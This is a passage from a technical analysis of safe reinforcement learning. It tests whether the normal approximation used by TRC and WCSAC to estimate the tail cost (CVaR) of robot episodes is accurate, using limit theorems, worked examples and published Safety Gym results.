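The errors have the same signs as for the two-point cost, and the largest underestimate is again near a share of α. The main difference is at a share of 1%, where the formula is only 2% too high instead of 85%. Here the easy episodes have costs that vary around 1, so the rare group accounts for much less of the estimate.

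The formula's error can be small at one tail mass and large at another. When 1% of layouts are hard, the worst 1% of episodes have an average cost of about 5.0, but the formula gives 2.37 at α = 0.01, which is 53% too low. The mean and variance are the same in both calculations. If a robot had to stay safe in the worst 1% of episodes, checking the formula only at α = 0.1, where the error is small, would be misleading.

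### Lower costs can raise the estimate

Training also depends on whether the estimate moves in the right direction when the policy changes. The normal formula is not monotone, so lowering the cost of some episodes without raising any can increase the estimate. In the earlier example, where every episode had a cost of 10, lowering the cost to 0 in half of the episodes raised the estimate from 10 to 13.8, although the true CVaR stayed at 10.

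A different positive coefficient on the standard deviation would not fix this. When a few episodes drop to zero cost, the mean falls in proportion to their number, but the standard deviation rises with the square root of that number, so the estimate rises at first. In the same example, even the sharp upper bound rises from 10 to 20, because it covers the worst distribution with the new mean and variance.

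This can make the formula reject a policy but accept one that incurs costs more often. Suppose each episode has a cost of either 0 or 2 and the limit is 2.5, so no episode can exceed the limit. At α = 0.1, the formula accepts a policy only if the probability of a costly episode is at most 0.39 or at least 0.975.

The weight V is also the rate, per unit of probability, at which the estimate changes when a given episode cost increases slightly. This rate is negative for costs below μ − σ/k, so slightly reducing those costs raises the estimated tail cost. For the policy with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.8, the threshold at α = 0.125 is 0.51, so an episode that costs 0.4 has this problem. If σ is larger than kμ, the threshold is below zero, and small reductions in non-negative costs always lower the estimate.

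A policy can also change how often costly episodes occur. Turning a small share of the episodes with cost x into free ones raises the estimate if

μ > x/2 + σ/k

This holds for the same policy at any x below 1.03. The policy is within the limit and its moments look ordinary, so the problem isn't confined to policies that incur a cost in nearly every episode.

For a two-point cost with fixed L and α = 0.1, the estimate peaks at 1.51L when p is about 0.75. As p falls from 1 to 0.75, the estimate rises even though costly episodes become rarer. As p falls further, the estimate falls too.

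A recovery step, which only lowers the estimate, could therefore move the policy in the wrong direction. Suppose a single early decision leads to a cost of 20 with probability p = 0.9 and to no cost otherwise. The estimated tail cost is 28.5, above the limit of 2.5. Raising p to 0.95 lowers the estimate to 26.6, and raising it to 1 lowers it to 20. Repeated recovery steps would lead towards a policy that always incurs the cost of 20, which is eight times the limit.

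This problem is separate from the error in TRC's surrogate for the expected square. No cost comes before the decision here, so the surrogates have the right gradient. The problem comes from μ + kσ itself, and more data or better critics would not fix it.

A robot may also be able to lower the estimate by making its costly episodes less severe. Scaling every cost down by the same factor reduces μ and σ by that factor, so the estimate always falls. A neural network's update usually changes both the frequency and the severity of costs, and the combined effect may still be an improvement.

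The exact CVaR wouldn't provide a useful direction in this example either. It equals L for every p from 0.1 to 1, so its gradient with respect to p is zero until fewer than a tenth of the episodes are costly. Between p = 0.1 and p = 0.75, the normal formula's value falls as costly episodes become rarer, which is an advantage for training even where its estimate of the tail cost is wrong.

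## When cost returns are close to normal, and what measured ones look like

A cost return is a sum of many per-step costs, and a sum of many small, weakly dependent terms tends towards a normal distribution. This is the best argument for the normal formula, although Kim and Oh do not make it. Dearden, Friedman and Russell make it for discounted rewards in *Bayesian Q-learning*. They consider a normal distribution reasonable if γ is close to 1 and the process is ergodic, meaning roughly that its long-run behaviour does not depend on where it started.

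### The discounted central limit theorem

The ordinary central limit theorem gives every term the same weight, but discounting gives later costs less. Gerber (1971), in *The Discounted Central Limit Theorem and its Berry-Esseen Analogue*, proved a version for discounted sums. Suppose the per-step costs are independent and share one distribution, with mean m and standard deviation s. As γ approaches 1, the distribution of (C − μ)/σ approaches the standard normal. Gerber's proof also gives an error rate, which Katriel (2018), in *A quantitative discounted central limit theorem using the Fourier metric*, writes in this form:

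|P((C − μ)/σ ≤ x) − Φ(x)| ≤ 5.4 · (ρ/s³) · √(1−γ), for every x

Here ρ is the average of |c − m|³ for a single step's cost c. The error rate requires ρ to be finite, but Katriel shows that the limit requires only a finite variance.

The payments don't have to be independent either. *Approximations for the Distribution of Perpetuities with Small Discount Rates* (Blanchet and Glynn, 2018) proves a limit theorem that allows dependence. Its main condition is that, over long stretches, the running total of payments follows a straight line plus random fluctuations of a known type. If those fluctuations look like Brownian motion, the discounted sum is approximately normal.

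At γ = 0.99, Gerber's bound is almost uninformative. The ratio ρ/s³ is never below 1, so the bound is at least 0.54, while the whole tail has a probability of only 0.1. Even in the best case, the bound drops below 0.1 only when γ is above 0.9996. Because this is a worst-case bound, the actual error can be far smaller.

A small error in this sense still doesn't guarantee an accurate CVaR. The bound limits the absolute error in a probability, and an error of 0.02 is minor in the centre of the distribution but large in a tail of probability 0.1. The bound also doesn't depend on how large the tail costs are. If one episode in a thousand changes from an ordinary cost to a cost of 100, no cumulative probability moves by more than 0.001, but the CVaR at α = 0.1 rises by about 1, which is large relative to TRC's limit of 2.5.

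For a fixed α, the normal formula does become exact as γ approaches 1, because the variance of the standardised sum stays at 1, which rules out such outliers in the limit. However, the range of deviations over which the formula is accurate grows slowly. *The discounted limit theorems for large deviations* (Saulis and Deltuvienė, 2003) shows that, for bounded costs, the normal tail probability is correct in relative terms for deviations that are small compared with (1−γ)^(−1/6). Doubling that range requires dividing 1−γ by 64, for example from 0.01 to about 0.00016.

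### Independent costs at γ = 0.99

As an ideal case for the normal approximation, suppose each step has a cost of 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently of all other steps. Skewness is the average cubed deviation from the mean, divided by the cube of the standard deviation. A single step's cost has skewness (1−2p)/√(p(1−p)), which is 9.8 when p = 0.01.

Discounting multiplies the cubed deviation of the cost at time t by γ³ᵗ and its variance by γ²ᵗ. Both quantities add up across independent steps, so

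skewness of C = skewness of one step × (1−γ²)^1.5/(1−γ³)

The factor is 0.095 at γ = 0.99. The table compares the resulting cost returns with the normal formula.

| Steps with a cost | Mean of C | Skewness of C | True CVaR, α = 0.1 | Normal formula, α = 0.1 | Error, α = 0.1 | Error, α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 0.25 | 13.9 | 13.7 | 1% too low | 3% too low |
| 1% | 1 | 0.93 | 2.46 | 2.24 | 9% too low | 17% too low |
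| 0.1% | 0.1 | 3.0 | 0.69 | 0.49 | 29% too low | 42% too low |
| 0.01% | 0.01 | 9.5 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 34% too high | 69% too low |

The formula is very accurate when a tenth of all steps are costly. It gets worse as costs become rarer, and a safety constraint is meant to make them rare. A policy with costs on 1% of steps is already close to TRC's limit of 2.5, so policies that meet the limit belong in the lower rows or between them.

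Even in an episode of 1,000 steps, discounting can leave too few effective steps for averaging to make the cost return close to normal. With γ = 0.99, the cost return varies as much, relative to its mean, as an equally weighted sum of only 199 steps. At p = 0.01, about two of those steps incur a cost. The undiscounted total over 1,000 steps has a skewness of 0.31, a third of the discounted value.

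Raising γ reduces the skewness only slowly, roughly in proportion to √(1−γ). Reducing it to a tenth would take γ = 0.9999, but a 1,000-step episode ends long before the discounted sum at that γ has built up.

Blanchet and Glynn also derive a skewness correction to the normal approximation, which explains why the errors in the upper rows are underestimates. Applied to the tail average, the correction multiplies k(α) by about 1 + q × skewness/6, where q is the value at risk in standard deviations above the mean. At α = 0.1, each unit of skewness adds 21% to the coefficient. For p = 0.01 this gives a CVaR of 2.48, close to the true 2.46. For p = 0.0001 it gives 0.39, almost four times the true value, because that distribution is too far from normal for a small correction to be accurate.

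TRC's soft cost should help a little, because near misses add small amounts and make the per-step cost less skewed than in the example.

### Why real episodes are less normal

Real costs differ from the example in at least four ways.

**Costs come in runs.** A robot that enters a hazard usually stays there for several steps. Suppose about 1% of steps are still costly, but they come in visits of 20 steps, so a visit begins on only 0.05% of steps. The skewness of the cost return then rises from 0.93 to 4.2, and the normal formula underestimates the CVaR at α = 0.1 by more than a quarter instead of 9%. The limit theorem still applies, since a 20-step visit is short compared with a long enough horizon, but the horizon at γ = 0.99 is too short for the normal approximation to be accurate.

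**Some layouts are hard throughout an episode.** In TRC's Safety Gym tasks, a hazard may keep blocking the direct route until the episode ends. Averaging over steps can't remove this effect, because every step shares the same layout. In Dearden and colleagues' terms, the process isn't ergodic.

A longer horizon makes the problem worse. Suppose costs are independent once the layout is fixed, and occur on 1% of steps in easy layouts and 5% in hard ones. At γ = 0.99, the mean cost returns are 1 and 5, and the standard deviation within the easy layouts is 0.71. If episodes are long enough to use γ = 0.999, the means are 10 and 50, and that standard deviation is 2.2. The gap between the means grows from about 6 of these standard deviations to 18. Each group is closer to normal than before, but the mixture's two peaks are more clearly separated.

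**Episodes can end early.** If an episode ends after a few steps, its cost return has only a few terms. Random endings also add variation that does not average out. The robot in the earlier example incurs a cost of 1 at every step, and each step has a 1% chance of being the last. Its undiscounted total has a skewness of about 2, and this barely changes even if the average episode is a hundred times longer, because the total approaches an exponential distribution instead of a normal one.

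**A single cost can dominate the sum.** The central limit theorem requires many terms that each contribute little to the sum. In Kim and Oh's Jackal task, contact with an obstacle at step 100 of a 1,000-step episode would add 900 for the remaining steps, or 329 after discounting with γ = 0.99. All the ordinary costs of an episode can't exceed 100. Whether the robot hits an obstacle therefore determines almost the whole cost return, so the return is similar to a two-point cost.

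### The worst tenth in measured episodes

Tetteh and Fleming measured how costs vary between episodes for policies trained with several safe reinforcement learning methods. They ran each final policy for 100 test episodes of up to 1,000 steps, with a limit of 25 on the undiscounted total cost. The policy always took its mean action rather than sampling one, and in the navigation tasks each episode had a new layout. They estimated the CVaR at α = 0.1 as the average over the ten episodes with the highest total cost, then averaged the results over training runs, usually three.

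The ratio of this CVaR to the mean cost shows how concentrated the costs are. Dividing it by ten gives the share of total cost that falls in the worst tenth of episodes. For non-negative costs, the ratio can't exceed 1/α, which is ten here. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) uses the same bound to show how little a limit on the mean guarantees about the tail.

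The table shows some of Tetteh and Fleming's results. SAC is soft actor-critic, PPO is a simpler algorithm related to TRPO, and OQ-SAC is their variant of SAC that learns quantiles of the cost return.

| Task | Method | Mean cost | Average of worst tenth | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | TRPO with a Lagrangian weight | 47 | 110 | 2.3 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO with a Lagrangian weight | 55 | 229 | 4.2 |
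| PointGoal1 | CPO | 19 | 139 | 7.3 |
| PointGoal2 | SAC with a Lagrangian weight | 55 | 475 | 8.6 |
| PointPush1 | SAC with a Lagrangian weight | 8 | 76 | 9.5 |
| PointPush1 | OQ-SAC | 20 | 204 | about 10 |
| HalfCheetah | SAC with a Lagrangian weight | 308 | 597 | 1.9 |

Tetteh and Fleming report a ratio of tail average to mean cost of 10.2 for OQ-SAC on PointPush1. This exceeds the ceiling of 10 only because they rounded the mean, which must be at least 20.35 to be consistent with their reported tail average of 204. At least 99% of all cost was therefore in the worst tenth of episodes.

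These ratios are too high for a normal distribution. A normal cost return has a ratio of 1 + 1.755σ/μ, so a high ratio requires a standard deviation that is large relative to the mean, which puts much of the distribution below zero. If at most 5% of the distribution may lie below zero, the ratio can't exceed 2.07. Every navigation result Tetteh and Fleming report exceeds that limit, and a ratio of ten would put 42% of a normal distribution below zero.

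Their plots of how cost builds up within an episode, made over 40 episodes for one OQ-SAC policy per task, suggest the same causes. In the navigation tasks, the highest-cost episodes kept adding violations over much of their length, as expected if the robot gets stuck or the layout is hard throughout.

### Two groups, or a wide spread

A cost distribution can be far from normal even when its ratio is close to the normal value. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner incurs a cost of 1 at every step where its forward speed exceeds a threshold. The ratio of 1.9 would be compatible with a normal distribution, but when Tetteh and Fleming ran one SAC policy for 200 episodes, the costs formed two separate groups, with 85 episodes above 250. HalfCheetah has no hazards to rearrange, so such groups can form without random layouts.

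On PointButton1, where a robot must reach buttons among hazards, costs were spread more widely, and only 6 of 200 episodes had costs above 250. Tetteh and Fleming describe both policies as representative, though each distribution comes from a single policy.

The normal formula would probably overestimate the CVaR of the HalfCheetah policy. If the 85 costly episodes all had the same cost and the others had none, the formula's estimate at α = 0.1 would be 29% too high. Costs actually vary somewhat within each group, so the error would differ from 29%.

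A third example has a rare but severe group. Tetteh and Fleming varied the number of hazards in PointGoal1, with one OQ-SAC training run for each setting:

| Hazards | Episodes within the limit of 25 | CVaR at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 40.9 |
| 2 | 94% | 116.2 |
| 4 | 62% | 82.3 |
| 8 | 34% | 176.9 |
| 16 | 63% | 397.2 |

The policy trained with two hazards stayed within the cost limit of 25 more often than any other, yet its CVaR was more than four times the limit. Only six of its 100 episodes exceeded the limit. The CVaR of 116.2 is the average of the worst ten episodes, so those six must have had an average cost between 177 and 194. If the six had equal costs and all other episodes had zero cost, the normal formula would underestimate the CVaR by about a fifth.

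The table shows that the share of episodes within the limit is a poor indicator of CVaR. It can't show how the number of hazards affects the tail, because each setting has only one training run.

### From shape to error

Tetteh and Fleming don't report the standard deviation of cost across episodes, so nobody can calculate the normal formula's error from their published averages, or sometimes even tell whether the formula is too high or too low. For example, a policy with a mean cost of 20.4 and a CVaR of 204, like the OQ-SAC result on PointPush1, could have a standard deviation anywhere from 61 to 141 if no episode costs more than 1,000. The normal formula would then give a CVaR between 128 and 269, which is anywhere from 37% too low to 32% too high.

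None of these policies was trained with TRC, and most of the navigation policies exceeded even the limit on the mean. A method that limits μ + kσ might produce less extreme distributions, because large differences between episodes raise σ. Tetteh and Fleming also measured undiscounted totals of hard costs, while TRC assumes that the discounted sum of soft costs is normal. A policy that always takes its average action can also have a different spread of costs from the randomised policy that TRC evaluates during training.

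*Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tests the normal assumption more directly by comparing the original WCSAC with a version that fits a Weibull distribution instead. A Weibull distribution takes only non-negative values and can have a heavier tail than the normal. The constraint limited the probability that an episode's total cost exceeds a threshold to 20% or 10%. In the one environment tested, the Weibull version met both limits and the normal version met neither. The paper's proposed explanation is that a normal distribution can't match how quickly the real tail probability falls. This fits the skewed costs in the examples above, although the comparison concerns how often bad episodes occur, not their average cost.

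## What trained policies did

Kim and Oh tested TRC on Safety Gym's goal task with a point robot, a car and a four-legged robot called doggo. For each robot, they trained policies from five random seeds, with α = 0.125 and d = 0.025. The estimated tail cost ended below the limit for all three. It also stayed below the limit for a real Jackal robot, which drove ten episodes without hitting anything. However, they computed these tail costs with the normal formula, so the experiments can't show whether the formula is accurate.

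### TRC and its competitors

The doggo task was too hard to learn directly, so Kim and Oh first trained a low-level controller to walk to a given point. The safe learning algorithm then only had to choose the points. They compared their method with CPO, TRPO with a Lagrangian weight, WCSAC, and two methods that estimate CVaR from sampled episodes. For the two methods that limit only the mean cost, they tried limits of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.025 and reported the best result.

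TRC had the highest score (reward divided by one plus the number of violations) on every robot. It scored 12.9 on the point robot and 15.6 on the car, against 8.3 and 12.9 for CPO, the runner-up on both. It was only slightly ahead of WCSAC on doggo, with 11.1 against 10.5. Kim and Oh report an overall 1.93-fold improvement over the second-best method. Most of this improvement comes from the real Jackal, where TRC earned 3.9 times CPO's reward. The average ratio on the three simulated robots is 1.27.

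Both sampling methods scored zero or less, and their violation counts swung widely during training. Kim and Oh blame noise in the CVaR estimates from samples. If they are right, a closed formula could be useful even when it is biased. But both methods also use a Lagrangian weight. So does WCSAC, which scored −0.2 on the point robot even though it uses the closed formula. The trust region may therefore explain more of TRC's lead than the formula does.

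For the Jackal test, Kim and Oh trained the policies in simulation and ran them on the real robot without further training. TRC hit no obstacles in ten episodes, while CPO hit an obstacle in four of its ten. WCSAC also avoided every obstacle, but its total reward was −0.6, so it made no useful progress. If TRC and CPO were equally likely to crash, four crashes in their twenty episodes would all fall on CPO about 4% of the time. This is fair evidence that TRC was safer than CPO, but much weaker evidence of how safe TRC was, because a policy that crashes in a quarter of its episodes still has about a 6% chance of completing ten without a crash.

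### The reported tail costs without the normal assumption

To measure safety, Kim and Oh divided the number of steps each robot spent in hazard areas by the length of the episode. They then put the mean and variance of this violation rate into the normal formula. Because this evaluation uses the same normal approximation as the training, it could not reveal errors caused by the shape of the distribution, though it could reveal training failures caused by inaccurate surrogates or by critics that learned the wrong moments.

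Subtracting the mean from the reported CVaR and dividing by 1.647 recovers the standard deviation. The distribution-free bounds then give the highest CVaR possible for that mean and standard deviation. At α = 0.125, it is the smaller of eight times the mean and the mean plus 2.646 standard deviations. The last column below lists this calculated maximum, not a measured CVaR, and its ranges allow for rounding in the published figures.

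| Method and robot | Mean violation rate | CVaR by the normal formula | Highest possible CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRC, point | 0.003 | 0.017 | 0.024 (0.020 to 0.026) |
| TRC, car | 0.002 | 0.016 | 0.016 (0.012 to 0.020) |
| TRC, doggo | 0.004 | 0.019 | 0.028 (0.027 to 0.029) |
| TRC, real Jackal | 0.004 | 0.024 | 0.032 (0.028 to 0.036) |
| WCSAC, point | 0.016 | 0.167 | 0.128 (0.124 to 0.132) |
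| WCSAC, car | 0.003 | 0.067 | 0.024 (0.020 to 0.028) |

The CVaR limit is 0.025. Only TRC's result on the car is certain to meet it for any cost distribution. The result on the point robot probably meets it too, but rounding makes this slightly uncertain. On doggo and the Jackal, the true CVaR could be above the limit. It could also be well below the reported value, because the same mean and variance are consistent with almost any CVaR between the mean and the ceiling. The published figures are averages over training runs in simulation. Both bounds are linear in the mean and standard deviation, so they also apply to these averages, though a single run could be worse than the average.

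If the Jackal mean and variance come from the ten test episodes, a single episode must contain more than 80% of the violations, even allowing for rounding. For example, if one episode had violations on 4% of its steps and the other nine had none, the mean would be 0.004, the standard deviation 0.012 and the normal estimate 0.024, exactly as reported. The worst eighth of ten episodes is the worst episode plus a quarter of the next, and its average must have been at least 0.030. So the tail cost of these ten episodes was above the limit, even though the formula put it just below. This doesn't show whether the policy itself meets the limit, because one bad episode in ten is far too little data to estimate its CVaR.

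For WCSAC the formula errs in the other direction. WCSAC's reported CVaR of 0.067 on the car is impossible for a rate that can't be negative and has a mean of 0.003. Even allowing for rounding in the mean, the true CVaR can't be above 0.028, and if the mean were exactly 0.003, WCSAC would have met the limit. The reported figures imply a standard deviation about 13 times the mean. One episode in 170 with violations on half of its steps, and none in the others, would produce roughly these numbers. This could happen if the robot occasionally gets stuck in a hazard.

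The formula therefore exaggerated the difference between the two methods on the car. WCSAC's reported tail cost is four times TRC's, but their mean violation rates are 0.003 and 0.002. WCSAC's reported tail cost of 0.167 on the point robot is also impossible, but correcting it hardly matters because WCSAC's mean violation rate of 0.016 is already more than five times TRC's. TRC also keeps its large lead in score on both robots, since the scores don't depend on the normal formula.

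### A stricter cost in training

TRC's training constraint limits the discounted soft cost, not the violation rate. In the off-policy paper, Kim and Oh give this cost for the Safety Gym tasks as

c = 1/(1 + e^(−10(0.2 − x)))

where x is the distance to the nearest hazard. They count a violation when x is 0.2 or less, but at x = 0.5 the cost is still 0.047. A robot that always kept this distance would have no violations at all, yet its average cost per step would be almost twice the limit of 0.025. To meet the limit with a constant distance, it would have to stay about 0.57 away.

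This gives the trained policies a safety margin when the test counts only violations. Underestimating the tail during training could use up part of the margin without pushing the violation rate over the limit. The margin isn't guaranteed, though, because discounting gives little weight to hazards late in an episode.

### Violations under off-policy TRC

For off-policy TRC, Kim and Oh reported scores, violation rates and the total number of violations during training, again over five seeds, but not CVaR. They tested it on the three Safety Gym robots, a simulated Jackal and two walking tasks. In the walking tasks, the cost rose when a two-legged runner tilted its torso too far or when a walker's centre of mass dropped too low.

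The most informative comparison is between α = 0.125 and α = 1, with nothing else changed. At α = 1, the algorithm limits only the mean cost. The two versions had similar scores overall, but α = 0.125 had a lower score on the runner. It led to fewer violations during training on the runner, the point robot and the car, and about as many on the walker and doggo. In a sweep over more values of α on the point robot, reward and violations again both increased with α.

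The variance term therefore makes policies more cautious, and α adjusts how cautious they are. This doesn't require the formula to be correct, because any positive multiple of the standard deviation would tighten the limit. These results don't show whether α = 0.125 controls the worst eighth of episodes or some other share.

For the point robot, though, the mean is enough to show that the tail was within the limit. Kim and Oh tried seven combinations of batch size, new steps per update and buffer size, and the highest mean violation rate was 0.0024. Eight times that is 0.019, so the worst eighth of episodes averaged less than the limit of 0.025 in all seven cases, whatever the distribution. In the default setting, the mean was 0.0007 and the standard deviation 0.0035. The normal formula gives a CVaR of 0.0065, but the true value can't exceed 0.0056, or 0.0060 allowing for rounding. The formula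 overestimated the CVaR here, as it tends to when almost all episodes are free of violations.

In a second test on the real Jackal, neither TRC nor its off-policy version had any violations in ten episodes, while CPO had a failure. WCSAC and one of the sampling methods were not tested because their policies had kept the robot at its starting position in simulation.

Neither of Kim and Oh's papers reports the average of the worst episodes directly. The closest evidence comes from WCSAC, which uses the same formula but differs from TRC in its critic, constraint and Lagrangian weight.

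### A game with known cost shapes

Yang and colleagues ran the most direct test of the normal assumption by training WCSAC with two critics, one that assumes a normal cost distribution and one that learns quantiles. They designed a game in which an agency sends spies on missions. On each mission the spy chooses a risk level a between 0 and 1. The cost, which represents traces left behind, is drawn uniformly from between 0.5a and 1.5a, and riskier missions bring more reward on average.

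In the one-peak version, every spy completes 100 missions, and the limit on the total cost is 25. The total is a sum of many independent costs, so its distribution is very close to normal. In the two-peak version, a spy retires after five missions unless the average reward so far is above 0.15, and the limit is 15. Spies who retire early have very low total costs, which creates a second peak in the distribution.

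Yang and colleagues trained each agent for 30,000 steps and then ran the final policy for 10,000 episodes. This is enough to measure CVaR directly, since the worst tenth contains 1,000 episodes. With α = 1, where only the mean matters, the two critics gave almost the same results in both games. With α = 0.1, both met the limit in the one-peak game, but the quantile critic came closer to it, leaving less of the allowed cost unused. In the two-peak game, only the quantile critic met the limit. Across a range of α values, the normal critic met the limit in that game only when α was about 0.7 or higher, and it exceeded the limit by more as α fell further.

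The success in the one-peak game is weak evidence that the critic estimates the tail well. If a spy takes the same risk on every mission, the total cost has a mean of 100a and a standard deviation of 2.9a. The CVaR at α = 0.1 is 105a, just 5% above the mean, so a policy could end up near the limit even if the critic got the tail term badly wrong.

In a rough calculation for the two-peak game, the normal formula overestimates the tail, which suggests that the failure there involves more than the underestimation Yang and colleagues see in it. The calculation again assumes that the risk is constant, at a = 0.15, and that the agency checks the average reward only once. About 2.4% of spies retire early, and the rest have total costs close to 15. The mean is 14.7 and the standard deviation 2.2, so the normal formula gives 18.6 at α = 0.1, while the true CVaR is about 15.8. Even with exact moments,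 the formula is 18% too high because the few low-cost episodes raise the standard deviation but add nothing to the upper tail.

Other policies don't easily reverse this. Even if a spy takes no risk on the first five missions, the chance of early retirement is 22.5%, so more than three quarters of spies complete the game under any policy. In a simple two-group distribution, the formula underestimates the worst tenth only if the costly group is much smaller than three quarters. A policy could still create a costly minority by taking very different risks with different surviving spies, but there is no obvious incentive in the game to do so.

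So the normal critic probably failed because of how it learned or used the moments. The downward bias of its variance loss is one possible cause. WCSAC also adjusts its Lagrangian weight using an average over stored states, not only starting states. The experiment is good evidence that a quantile critic worked better inside WCSAC in this game, but weaker evidence about the formula with accurate moments, which an improved version of TRC would have.

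### Tails and means in Safety Gym

Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison on three navigation tasks with ten random seeds each. StaticEnv has one fixed hazard and one fixed goal, and only the robot's starting position changes. PointGoal has several hazards and a fragile vase, while CarButton also has moving obstacles and wrong buttons. The team ran 1,000 test episodes per method and averaged the total costs of the worst 500 to estimate the CVaR at α = 0.5. Each cell gives the mean total cost, followed by this CVaR estimate.

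| Critic and α in training | StaticEnv, limit 8 | PointGoal, limit 25 | CarButton, limit 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, α = 1 | 8.0 / 13.4 | 40.4 / 61.2 | 65.0 / 80.9 |
| Normal, α = 0.5 | 6.2 / 7.3 | 37.2 / 38.3 | 58.5 / 63.0 |
| Quantile, α = 1 | 7.8 / 9.6 | 23.4 / 28.7 | 24.0 / 32.3 |
| Quantile, α = 0.5 | 5.1 / 7.2 | 20.8 / 22.6 | 16.0 / 20.1 |

In StaticEnv, the normal critic with α = 0.5 kept the cost tail within the limit and earned more reward than the quantile critic (0.66 versus 0.40). In the two harder tasks, its cost tail far exceeded the limit. Yang and colleagues point out that the measured costs in those tasks were clearly not normally distributed, and take this as a reason to prefer quantiles.

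But the shape of the tail can't be the main cause of these failures, because the policies exceeded the limit on average too. The normal formula adds a positive amount to the mean, so with a mean of 37.2, accurate moments would have produced an estimate above 37.2, well over the limit of 25. Discounting complicates this slightly, because the converted limit on discounted costs is only approximate. The version with α = 1, which doesn't use the standard deviation, failed in the same two tasks.

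The Lagrangian weights support this explanation. In PointGoal and CarButton, the weights quickly became small with the normal critic, although the real costs were far above the limit. Yang and colleagues conclude that the algorithm wrongly treated an unsafe policy as safe and stopped improving it. With the quantile critic, the weights changed drastically at first and the policies finished within the limit. Yang and colleagues suggest that quantile regression may improve exploration and reduce overfitting, which would help even when the constraint is only on the mean.

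The extra safety came with lower reward. Training with the quantile critic at α = 0.5 gave a reward of 9.2 in PointGoal, compared with 19.5 for the normal critic, and 0.6 in CarButton, compared with 7.1. Some of that difference comes from obeying the limit.

The average cost of the worst half of episodes is also a mild test of tail risk. For the normal critic with α = 0.5 in PointGoal, it was only 1.1 higher than the average over all episodes, so the better half must have averaged 36.2. These averages don't measure the cost of the worst tenth or eighth of episodes.

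### WCSAC on walking robots

Tetteh and Fleming measured the worst tenth directly. They trained WCSAC with a normal critic and α = 0.1 on HalfCheetah and three other walking tasks with a speed threshold. They tested it the same way as their other policies, again with a cost limit of 25. The results below are averages over three seeds.

| Task | Reward | Average of worst tenth |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,756 | 0 |
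| Ant | −683 | 4.5 |
| Walker2d | 481 | 34.3 |
| Hopper | 1,016 | 179.8 |

The trained policies succeeded on HalfCheetah, earning a high reward with no violations in the tail. The Ant robot also stayed within the limit, but its reward was −683 and it had not learned to walk properly. A robot that barely moves can easily stay under a speed limit. On Walker2d and Hopper, the tail cost exceeded the limit on average, with large differences between seeds.

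The Hopper result doesn't show that the normal formula failed, because the algorithm never compared its CVaR estimate with the limit. Tetteh and Fleming fixed the penalty weight at 5, whereas the original WCSAC raises it when the estimated CVaR is too high. With a fixed weight, even a perfect CVaR estimate could lead to a policy far above the limit of 25. A higher weight might have produced a safe policy with the same critic.

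Tetteh and Fleming's own method, OQ-SAC, kept the worst tenth on Hopper at 1.0. It used a penalty weight of 30 on that task, three cost critics instead of one, an exploration bonus and extra training on costly steps. When they replaced its CVaR penalty with a penalty on the mean, the tail on Hopper stayed at 0.5 and the reward was higher. A safe tail on this task therefore did not require an accurate model of the tail, which makes the normal formula less likely to have caused WCSAC's failure.

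### Rare costs by design

The formula should be least accurate when large costs are rare. *BCPPO* (Hou, Chen and Rui, 2026) created this case by replacing the usual costs with a small penalty for effort plus a spike of 5 or 10 on any step where the robot's observation vector has a norm above 15. It compared seven methods on five tasks, including its own reproduction of WCSAC with a normal critic, using five seeds per task for each method and 20 test episodes per policy. It reports the average cost of the worst 5% of episodes, which is the single worst episode out of 20.

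| Task | Reward | Mean cost per step | Worst of 20 episodes | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal1 | −0.01 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.65 |
| Button1 | −4.80 | 1.256 | 1.384 | 0.65 |
| Push1 | −2.25 | 0.608 | 1.078 | 0.65 |
| Hopper | 3,129 | 0.010 | 0.016 | 0.0159 |
| Ant | −195 | 3.906 | 4.443 | 3.4 |

On Button1 and Ant the mean cost was already over the limit, so the shape of the tail again can't fully explain the failure. On Goal1 the robot was safe but earned no reward. Only Push1 had a mean within the limit and a tail well above it, which is the pattern a CVaR constraint is supposed to prevent. This result is consistent with the normal formula underestimating the tail, but the standard deviation across the five seeds was 0.63 for the mean and 0.77 for the tail, so some of the policies may also have exceeded the limit on average.

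On Hopper, WCSAC did much better for Hou and colleagues than the same basic method did for Tetteh and Fleming. It earned four times the reward of Hou and colleagues' own method, with a cost tail almost exactly at the limit. The two studies used different costs, limits and settings, and their opposite results suggest that these choices matter a great deal.

Hou and colleagues say their WCSAC runs can't separate the effect of the normal cost model from the effects of reusing old data and applying published settings to new costs. The spikes also don't correspond to a physical danger. The length of the observation vector means something different for each robot, so the threshold of 15 is an artificial stress test.

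### Too much caution with a quantile critic

*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) shows that a WCSAC agent can get stuck even with a quantile critic and no normal assumption. So WCSAC's Jackal did not necessarily freeze because the normal formula overestimated the tail so badly that standing still was the only option.

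McCarthy and colleagues placed the agent in a small grid world with two routes to a goal. The short route has a lower average cost but a small chance of meeting a guard, which pushes the cost far above the limit. The long route has a fixed cost within the limit, so a risk-averse agent should take it. When the guard was rare enough, WCSAC took neither route. They reason that the agent overestimated the cost of the long route and then explored too little to find out that it was safe.

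McCarthy and colleagues' method, ORAC, adds a separate exploration policy that favors actions whose reward might be high and whose tail cost might be low, based on how much several critics disagree. ORAC found the long route. They also report that it balanced reward and cost better than WCSAC on two Safety-Gymnasium tasks and a building energy simulation.

Since both methods estimate the tail from quantiles, the improvement comes from exploration, not the normal formula. Kim and Oh gave a similar explanation for WCSAC's poor results in their own tests. If a policy has many violations early in training, the Lagrangian weight rises quickly and the policy becomes too cautious, especially on the Jackal, where a single contact incurs such a large cost. An overestimate from the normal formula could make this worse, but a robot that stops moving is not evidence that the formula overestimated the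 tail.

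## Correcting the tail estimate while keeping the trust-region update

The smallest correction to TRC changes one number. It replaces the normal coefficient k(α) with the distribution-free coefficient h(α) = √((1−α)/α), the largest that any cost distribution with the same mean and variance can require. The constraint becomes

Ĵ_C + h(α)·√(Ĵ_S − Ĵ_C²) ≤ d/(1−γ)

The correction leaves the critics and the trust region unchanged, gives the algorithm nothing extra to learn, and needs no new code. At α = 0.125, h is 2.646, which is also the normal coefficient at α = 0.0106. An engineer can therefore run TRC with α set to 0.0106 and treat the result as a limit on the mean cost of the worst eighth of episodes.

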